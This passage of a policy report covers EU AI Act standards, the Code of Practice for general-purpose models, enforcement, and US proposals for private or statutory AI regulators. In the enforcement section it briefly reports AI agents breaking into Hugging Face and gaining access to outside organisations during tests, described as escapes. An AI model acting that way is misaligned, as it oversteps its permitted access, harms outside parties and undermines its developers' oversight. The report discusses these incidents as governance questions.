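The other case concerned access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that had posted American standards online, and an Irish group asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in letting people see standards that form part of EU law.

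A small developer should therefore be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission without paying for it. The standards bodies, like ASTM, dislike this because they sell their documents. In late 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission for releasing standards based on their texts.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. Its January 2025 report had found that just over half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies, and about a tenth represented civil society. A head count is weak evidence of influence, because a consultant may have several clients and one persistent expert can change a draft more than ten silent ones. Still, outsiders cannot easily check who has influence. When the group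 asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

Companies bring useful knowledge of the technology, but they can also pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few charities can afford. The Commission partly addresses this imbalance by requiring CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small companies and public-interest groups take part. The EU also pays for some of these groups to participate, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), though they can't vote on the final text.

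Outsiders can't follow the drafting either. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) said that all ongoing projects were confidential and referred readers to their national standards bodies for details.

Critics also object that technical committees make choices about values. If a committee writes a test for bias in the CV program, it may have to choose whether men and women should have equal selection rates or equal error rates. When the two groups' qualifications differ in the data, a program often can't achieve both. Statisticians can explain the conflict, but choosing which rates to equalize is a value judgement.

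In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the *James Elliott* judgment. The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check each standard against the law, but said it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the Act's requirements.

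That leaves the committee free to choose between the two tests for bias, since either might satisfy the Act. The Commission could refuse to publish a reference to the standard, and the Act also lets it write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. But using either power late in the process could add years of delay, which gives the committee an advantage.

The 2024 ruling doesn't help with the drafting stage. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for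 AI*, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to comply, because the Ombudsman can't issue binding orders.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's standards request covers high-risk systems, so the resulting standards won't specify how OpenAI should test whether Astra can break into a browser. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

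These duties began in August 2025, and no harmonised standard explained how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that guidance. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies govern themselves. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2023 white paper on frontier models and the paper on risk thresholds.

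Experts chosen by public authorities wrote the Code, and about 1,000 participants from industry, universities, governments and civil society commented on successive drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

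### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must either add safeguards and assess the risk again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

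The Code doesn't specify how many expected deaths, or what chance of a disaster, would be unacceptable. Each developer chooses its own criteria and applies them. It must send the AI Office its framework, and a report on each model by the time that model goes on the EU market. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, but the developer doesn't need its approval before release.

Once Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as published in 2025, OpenAI could no longer point to a higher tier that the model hadn't reached. The Code would seem to require OpenAI to define a higher tier or justify a different test of acceptability. Either would make the company say in advance what would be too dangerous even with Astra's safeguards, though OpenAI would still set that limit itself.

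The Code also affects who makes the decision inside a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it harder for an executive who wants an early launch to approve the safety work alone, but the same company may still pay all of these people.

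Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the rules. The best reply is that in 2025 nobody could have justified one precise limit for every model, and a badly chosen limit might have been worse than none. That reply will become less convincing if developers' frameworks begin to converge and the AI Office still doesn't set a minimum.

### Signatories and outsiders

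*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists the best-known signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, which Soares calls X, accepted the safety and security chapter but objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. The Commission's first list of about two dozen signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers, though companies can still join.

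| Developer | Position on the Code | What it must justify by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Nothing, if it follows the Code |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Refused | All its duties |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the first list | All their duties, for models they put on the EU market |

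Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't exempt it from the Act. Non-signatories have the same legal duties as signatories and must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means. The Commission has suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code and explain any gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

Signing the Code brings less protection than following a harmonised standard. Under the Act, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only those who follow harmonised standards get the presumption of conformity. A signatory gets a predictable way to argue its case, and the Commission may treat its commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. These benefits are modest, and a company with good lawyers might prefer to write and defend its own safety plan.

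The Act covers foreign developers that place models on the EU market and generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact. But if a developer has no European staff or revenue and has already published its model's parameters, an order to withdraw the model may have very little effect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office couldn't punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to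 €600 million, compared with the $3 million maximum in the bill the Illinois Senate passed. But developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The AI Office didn't name these companies, so the public can't tell whether any Chinese developers were among them.

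The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had signed the Code. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed the formal requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

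Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The companies could point out that the Act excludes research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. The Commission could answer that developers of models with systemic risk must also deal with risks that stem from "development". Its case is stronger if the model was already on the market when it escaped. The Code also helps the Commission against signatories, who promised to manage risks throughout a model's life. The dispute over the Act's wording would matter more for a company that hadn't signed.

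Virkkunen would apparently be stricter than the Code. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Code allows a developer to release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, as OpenAI says it did with Astra.

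Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and market bans. They argued that the strictest duties still depend on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and test results. An information request can't verify those claims if the developer's own tests are poor.

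The AI Office may also be cautious because, as Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note, it isn't legally independent of the Commission, and the Commission also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Fining Meta for ignoring the safety rules could provoke the same response, however strong the technical evidence.

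The Commission is also drafting rules for imposing fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the AI Office five years to act. Investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help the office pursue a developer that stalls, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

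## Handing the decision to a private regulator: proposals and constitutional limits

In Europe, private experts write much of the detail of AI rules, but public authorities enforce them. Several American proposals would let a private body do some of the supervision too. Many use FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, as a starting point. They differ over who would have to join, who would pay, and whether a government official would have the final say over a model's release. Whether American courts would allow a proposal depends largely on that last point.

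### Why brokers can't stay outside FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, sets exams for the people who sell securities and inspects firms' books. Its money comes from the industry's fees and fines, not from Congress. Brokerage firms have seats on its board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber theirs.

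Federal law forbids most brokers to trade securities for the public unless they belong to a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers, so they must join it even if they object to its rules.

Membership was voluntary at first. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations, and FINRA's predecessor pressed outsiders to join by forbidding its members to give them trade discounts. In the 1960s Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets, to regulate the firms that still stayed out. The SEC regulated this small group directly until 1983, when Congress ended that arrangement and required the firms to join.

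The SEC also supervises FINRA itself. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which usually invites public comments and approves a rule only if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC can also rewrite or delete existing rules. If FINRA finds that a broker has traded recklessly with a pensioner's savings, it can fine him, suspend him or bar him from the industry. He can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and finally to a federal appeals court.

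Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because a statute bars an expelled firm from most of its business. An AI body could copy FINRA's exams, inspections and fines, but without a similar statute a developer could avoid them all by never joining, or by resigning when the body objected to a model.

### What the AI proposals take from FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), AI laboratories would fund the body and the government would oversee it. It would examine the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Coordinating a slowdown would go beyond FINRA's role, since FINRA doesn't decide how fast the brokerage industry should grow.

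Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted a body with federal oversight at first. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled because a draft White House executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Even a signed order probably couldn't have required every developer to join, since a president generally needs authority from Congress to impose such a duty on private companies. The order could have required companies that sell AI to the government to join, but a developer with no federal contracts could have ignored that requirement.

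OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on one. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hadn't set out its enforcement powers, and they don't appear to have launched it by early December.

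Certifying auditors could give the authority some influence over developers that haven't joined. If insurers or large customers began to insist on an audit by a certified auditor, these developers might need one anyway. This influence would again depend on contracts, and it wouldn't reach a developer that gives its model away or sells to people who don't care about audits. The founders could try to deny such a developer their cloud services, but they would risk an antitrust claim.

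During the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic also said that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. If Congress gave that job to an agency, the statute would define which developers the agency covered, so coverage would not depend on developers joining an organization. The agency could still hire private experts to run its tests.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is bound | Who could stop a release |
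|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | AI laboratories | Outsiders only if Congress makes membership compulsory | The body, under government oversight |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Presumably its founders and members | Companies that join | Members, if they agree to give it that power |
| A statutory agency | Depends on the statute | Every developer the statute covers | The agency |

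Six companies have signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House, which names them in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place a month later. Meta signed it, though it refused to sign the European Code of Practice. But each company hires its own auditor, and the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

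### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put private verifiers under a federal official. It calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs), as California's SB 813 does, but the federal bill would require the largest developers to hire one.

The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in the state laws. The financial thresholds are measured for the company and its affiliates combined, over the previous 36 months.

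| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO for continuous assessment |

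A company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $30 billion but had no products to sell would therefore remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework, even if it were training the most dangerous model in the country. Lawmakers presumably included revenue to spare small businesses, but the $10 billion spending threshold already exempts them.

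The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. That makes sense for inflation but less sense for computing power, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could one day do what Astra does now, the agency would need a new law from Congress before it could cover that model.

Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bind those companies whether or not they had signed any commitment. It would leave out other developers because of their size, not because they had chosen to stay out.

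### How the bill defines acceptable risk

Unlike the state framework laws, the FRONTIER Act specifies what an IVO must look for. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk has roughly the same meaning as in the state laws. The harm must come from one of a few causes, such as a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

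Ana and Ben's virology model would probably pass under this definition, because general release would prevent far more deaths on average than it caused. Passing doesn't depend on whether a safer form of release, such as the vetted access Ben preferred, would keep most of the benefits. Under a stricter definition, a developer would have to show that the extra benefit of general release justified the extra danger.

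The decision also depends on whose benefits count. Suppose a model would add $200 billion a year to the economy, mostly for its developer and its customers, but would carry a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The average loss is $100 billion a year, so an IVO that compared only average gains and losses would approve the model, even though most of the disaster's victims would have gained little from it. Another IVO could give extra weight to very large losses and reject the same model, and the bill's wording would allow either decision.

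Congress would set a principle and leave the level of acceptable risk to others. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for assessments and would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before the IVO could be licensed. This makes a public official responsible for the value judgement, but the official could easily approve two plans that treat the same risk differently. A developer would then have good reason to hire the more lenient IVO.

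The bill excludes two kinds of risk from an IVO's assessment. The first is risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, which is sensible because the model adds little to that risk. The second is risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an IVO couldn't object that a model was too unreliable for a lawful autonomous weapon, even if a mistake might kill hundreds of people. Anthropic and the Pentagon would still have to settle that dispute by contract or in court.

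### What a verifier could do about a dangerous model

An IVO would have access to a developer's staff, records and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would assess the developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it releases. The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have a week after that to say whether the response was good enough.

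If corrective action wasn't mandatory, the IVO couldn't order the developer to do anything. The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access or failing to reply, but apparently none for replying to a recommendation and rejecting it. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this gap, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The developer would also have to publish a redacted report, which could worry its customers.

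Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, and only if it presented an "imminent" catastrophic risk. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without a prior hearing if there was no time for one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

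Many dangerous models would probably fall between these two levels. Suppose an IVO concludes that a model could help a skilled criminal attack hospitals, but knows of nobody planning to. The model's safeguards may be inadequate, but the risk may not be imminent. The developer could then keep selling the model while it disputed the report. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending, which gives a cautious Secretary wide discretion to wait.

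The emergency power would also limit the government, because no official, including the President, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. In June, the government gave Anthropic no details of its concern about Fable 5. Under the bill, it would have had to state at least a preliminary basis for its order, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing with access to the information behind the order. But Anthropic would have had to wait for a final order before bringing an ordinary court challenge. Officials might also have avoided the bill's requirements by giving a different reason for using their export powers.

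### The bill's progress in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. They drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

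Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would require more incident reporting. It would also require audits and disclosures when developers use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement.

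The two sponsors may differ most over state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she hadn't released the full text. The bill could lose support from companies that want a single national rule if it includes her change, or from lawmakers who want to protect the laws in California, New York and Illinois if it doesn't.

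The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate at a 1 December conference both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. An industry representative expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

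### When a private body may use public power

The private nondelegation doctrine is a constitutional rule that bars government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private party. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, to set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down as delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the people setting the rules were private and might have interests opposed to those of the competitors they would bind.

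Congress tried again in 1937, this time letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this scheme because the commission set the prices and the boards worked under it. Producers who refused to join, including the company that brought the case, had to pay a tax of 19.5% on their sales.

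The two cases allow a private body to do a lot of the work. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, then decides how much telecommunications companies must pay. The challengers called the FCC a rubber stamp because its approval is automatic if it does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that the company advises the FCC, which controls the company's work and makes the decision.

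So an agency needs the power to change a private body's result, but doesn't have to repeat all of its calculations. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that she doubted whether private nondelegation was an independent doctrine, but no other justice joined her opinion.

### Horse racing and the power to punish

The harder cases are about enforcement. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for the whole sport, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law bound racecourses and trainers who had not asked for a national regulator.

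The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the amended law in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could now write rules about how the authority investigates and punishes people, and could review each penalty afresh.

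In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the private horse-racing authority's rule-making was now lawful, but still rejected its enforcement powers. The authority could search premises, demand documents, bring lawsuits and impose penalties, and the FTC would usually become involved only at the end. The judges contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can take over FINRA's enforcement or withdraw its power to regulate. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horse-racing cases back for the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, without deciding which court was right.

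Both courts accepted that the FTC could eventually correct a bad decision, but a penalty can do its damage before anyone reviews it. In November 2024, after FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, the D.C. Circuit held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because Alpine might be out of business by the time it won.

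### Whether FINRA's staff are government officers

Alpine also relied on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution. Officers of the United States, who exercise significant government power, must be appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges are officers. FINRA's hearing officers do very similar work, but FINRA hires them itself.

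FINRA answers that it is a private organisation, so its staff aren't government officers. Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit wrote in 2023 that Alpine's challenge would probably succeed, but the court's 2024 ruling didn't decide the point. The more FINRA stresses that it is private, the more it needs the SEC's supervision to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but if a court decides that it is part of the government, its appointments may be invalid.

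### Which AI proposals would survive

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would probably violate neither rule, because it would have no government power. Its decisions would bind only its members, who would consent to them. That would change if Congress required every developer to get the authority's approval before releasing a model and gave no agency the power to overrule the authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could then decide whether Meta could sell a competing product, which is very close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*.

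Hassabis's proposed regulator could survive a constitutional challenge if Congress gave a federal agency the same powers over it that the SEC has over FINRA. The agency would have to be able to change the regulator's rules and reconsider its decisions. An industry-wide slowdown would need particular care, because rivals would be limiting one another's output, much as the coal producers limited working hours. The regulator could recommend a slowdown, but only a public official should order it.

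The power to block a release is also vulnerable to constitutional challenge, especially after the Alpine ruling. A small developer might run out of money while waiting for an agency to review the body's refusal. But letting the release go ahead during the review could be worse, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having a private IVO report the danger and the Secretary issue a provisional order. Hassabis's body could work the same way.

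The FRONTIER Act's IVOs look fairly safe under *Consumers' Research*. They would gather facts, give opinions and refer cases to officials, but they couldn't write binding rules, fine anyone or suspend a model. The Under Secretary would approve an IVO's methods and could order another assessment to check its findings, which would help answer a challenger who argued that the IVO effectively sets the level of acceptable risk. The IVOs' staff would also be less likely to count as officers, because they wouldn't decide cases.

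A statutory agency would avoid the private nondelegation problem. Congress would still have to give it a principle to follow, but the Supreme Court has accepted broad ones. A court would probably accept an instruction to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, even though that instruction would leave hard choices to the agency.

These rules make private regulation less attractive. Its supporters want a body that knows more than the government and acts faster. The Constitution requires an official who can overrule that body, and an official who doesn't understand the tests can't do this well. Congress would therefore have to pay for expertise inside the government even if a private body did most of the work.

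### Who pays the examiner

A private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income may hesitate to offend them. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are the usual cautionary example. Since the 1970s, borrowers have generally paid for their own ratings. American financial rules also relied on these ratings, so borrowers needed them whether or not investors found them useful.

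Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. This gave the agencies a reason not to examine the securities too closely. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received that rating during the year, according to Congress's commission on the crisis. The agencies' incentives don't explain all of these mistakes, because poor data and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed.

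FINRA is also funded by the industry it regulates, but a broker can't switch to a more lenient regulator, so the more likely problem is that FINRA gradually comes to sympathize with the firms it supervises. IVOs would be more like the rating agencies, because several could compete for the same few very large developers. Losing one client might cost an IVO a third of its income.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this partly through licensing. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. But disasters are rare, and even if an IVO's leniency added a 1% chance of disaster each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

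Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed IVOs, because the bill would protect them from almost all claims over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over a death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few organisations would accept a job in which one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill would also protect IVOs that were grossly careless. Capping damages instead would keep some incentive to be careful.

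The simplest remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a compulsory levy on the industry. Developers would still pay for the assessments, but they couldn't reward a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one. Congress did something similar for company audits in 2002, when it created a board to oversee auditors and funded it mainly through a levy on the companies being audited. A levy fixed by statute would also make it harder for a president to retaliate against a regulator by cutting its funding.

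The bill introduced in July instead requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which apparently lets the developer choose its own. But it requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs are independent and to recommend changes. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

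Congress has considered assigning examiners in the credit-rating industry. In 2010 it told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would choose the agency that first rated certain complex securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, and borrowers still generally choose who rates them.

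## How other fields dealt with outsiders

Most American brokers join FINRA because Congress left them no other way to trade with the public. Medicine, genetics, DNA manufacturing and nuclear power have also had to deal with people who never agreed to the rules, often with less help from a legislature. In each field, it matters who wrote the limit, who hadn't agreed to it, what made it binding, and what happened to someone who ignored it.

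### Doctors need a licence and programmers don't

In the early 1880s, West Virginia made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate from the state board of health. Frank Dent had treated patients there for about six years and had a diploma, but the board didn't consider his college reputable. A court fined him $50. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because a state may demand proof of skills that patients can't judge for themselves.

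Every American state now forbids practising medicine without a licence, and people who do so can go to prison. Doctors hold most of the seats on the state licensing boards, and the profession writes most of the exams and clinical standards. Most American doctors don't belong to the American Medical Association and lose little by staying out, but they still need a licence to treat patients.

Licensing boards can also restrict outsiders too much. In North Carolina, a dental board run mainly by practising dentists sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop whitening teeth without a dental licence. Many recipients worked in mall kiosks and charged less than dentists. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. An AI licensing board made up of engineers from the largest laboratories would need similar supervision, especially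 if it could shut down a smaller competitor.

Computing has codes of ethics but no general licence. The main professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), both tell their members to avoid harm. Either society can expel a member who ignores its code, but she can still work as a programmer, and neither can discipline programmers who never joined.

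Some engineers tried to bring licensing to software. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and in 2013 the national council of engineering licensing boards introduced an exam for them. Only 81 people took it before the council dropped it in 2019. Most American engineers who work for a company don't need a personal licence, so few programmers had a reason to sit the exam. The ACM had opposed licensing because it thought software engineers didn't yet know enough about making software reliable for a licence to mean much.

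### Whether AI development could be a licensed activity

The ACM's objection applies strongly to AI. A medical board can ask a candidate how to treat a heart attack, because doctors broadly agree on the answer. AI researchers don't agree on how to make a powerful model safe, so an exam could test whether a candidate knows the usual methods, but it couldn't show whether those methods are good enough.

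It's also hard to say which activity would need the licence. A law that forbade unlicensed "AI development" would cover students who train small models as homework, along with an enormous number of other people who will never work on anything dangerous. It might still miss a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, so a broad licensing requirement could also face a constitutional challenge.

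A narrower licence seems more practical. A statute could forbid a company to release a model above some threshold until a licensed safety engineer had signed the assessment, much as a city may require an engineer's signature on bridge plans. An engineer who signed a false assessment could lose the right to do that work anywhere in the country. That would give her a good reason to refuse a manager who wanted to launch early, and the manager couldn't replace her with someone unlicensed.

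The signature would be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a public authority would still have to set how much risk the signer may approve. But such a licence would cover every developer above the threshold, whether or not it had joined a voluntary scheme, and the whole occupation wouldn't have to become a profession first.

### Recombinant DNA and the power of research money

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create bacteria able to spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the danger better.

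The request had no legal force, yet historians know of no one who openly defied it. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The pause also lasted only months, and waiting for a meeting was probably easier than giving up a line of research for good. At that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, about 150 people, most of them scientists, agreed to resume most experiments under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk.

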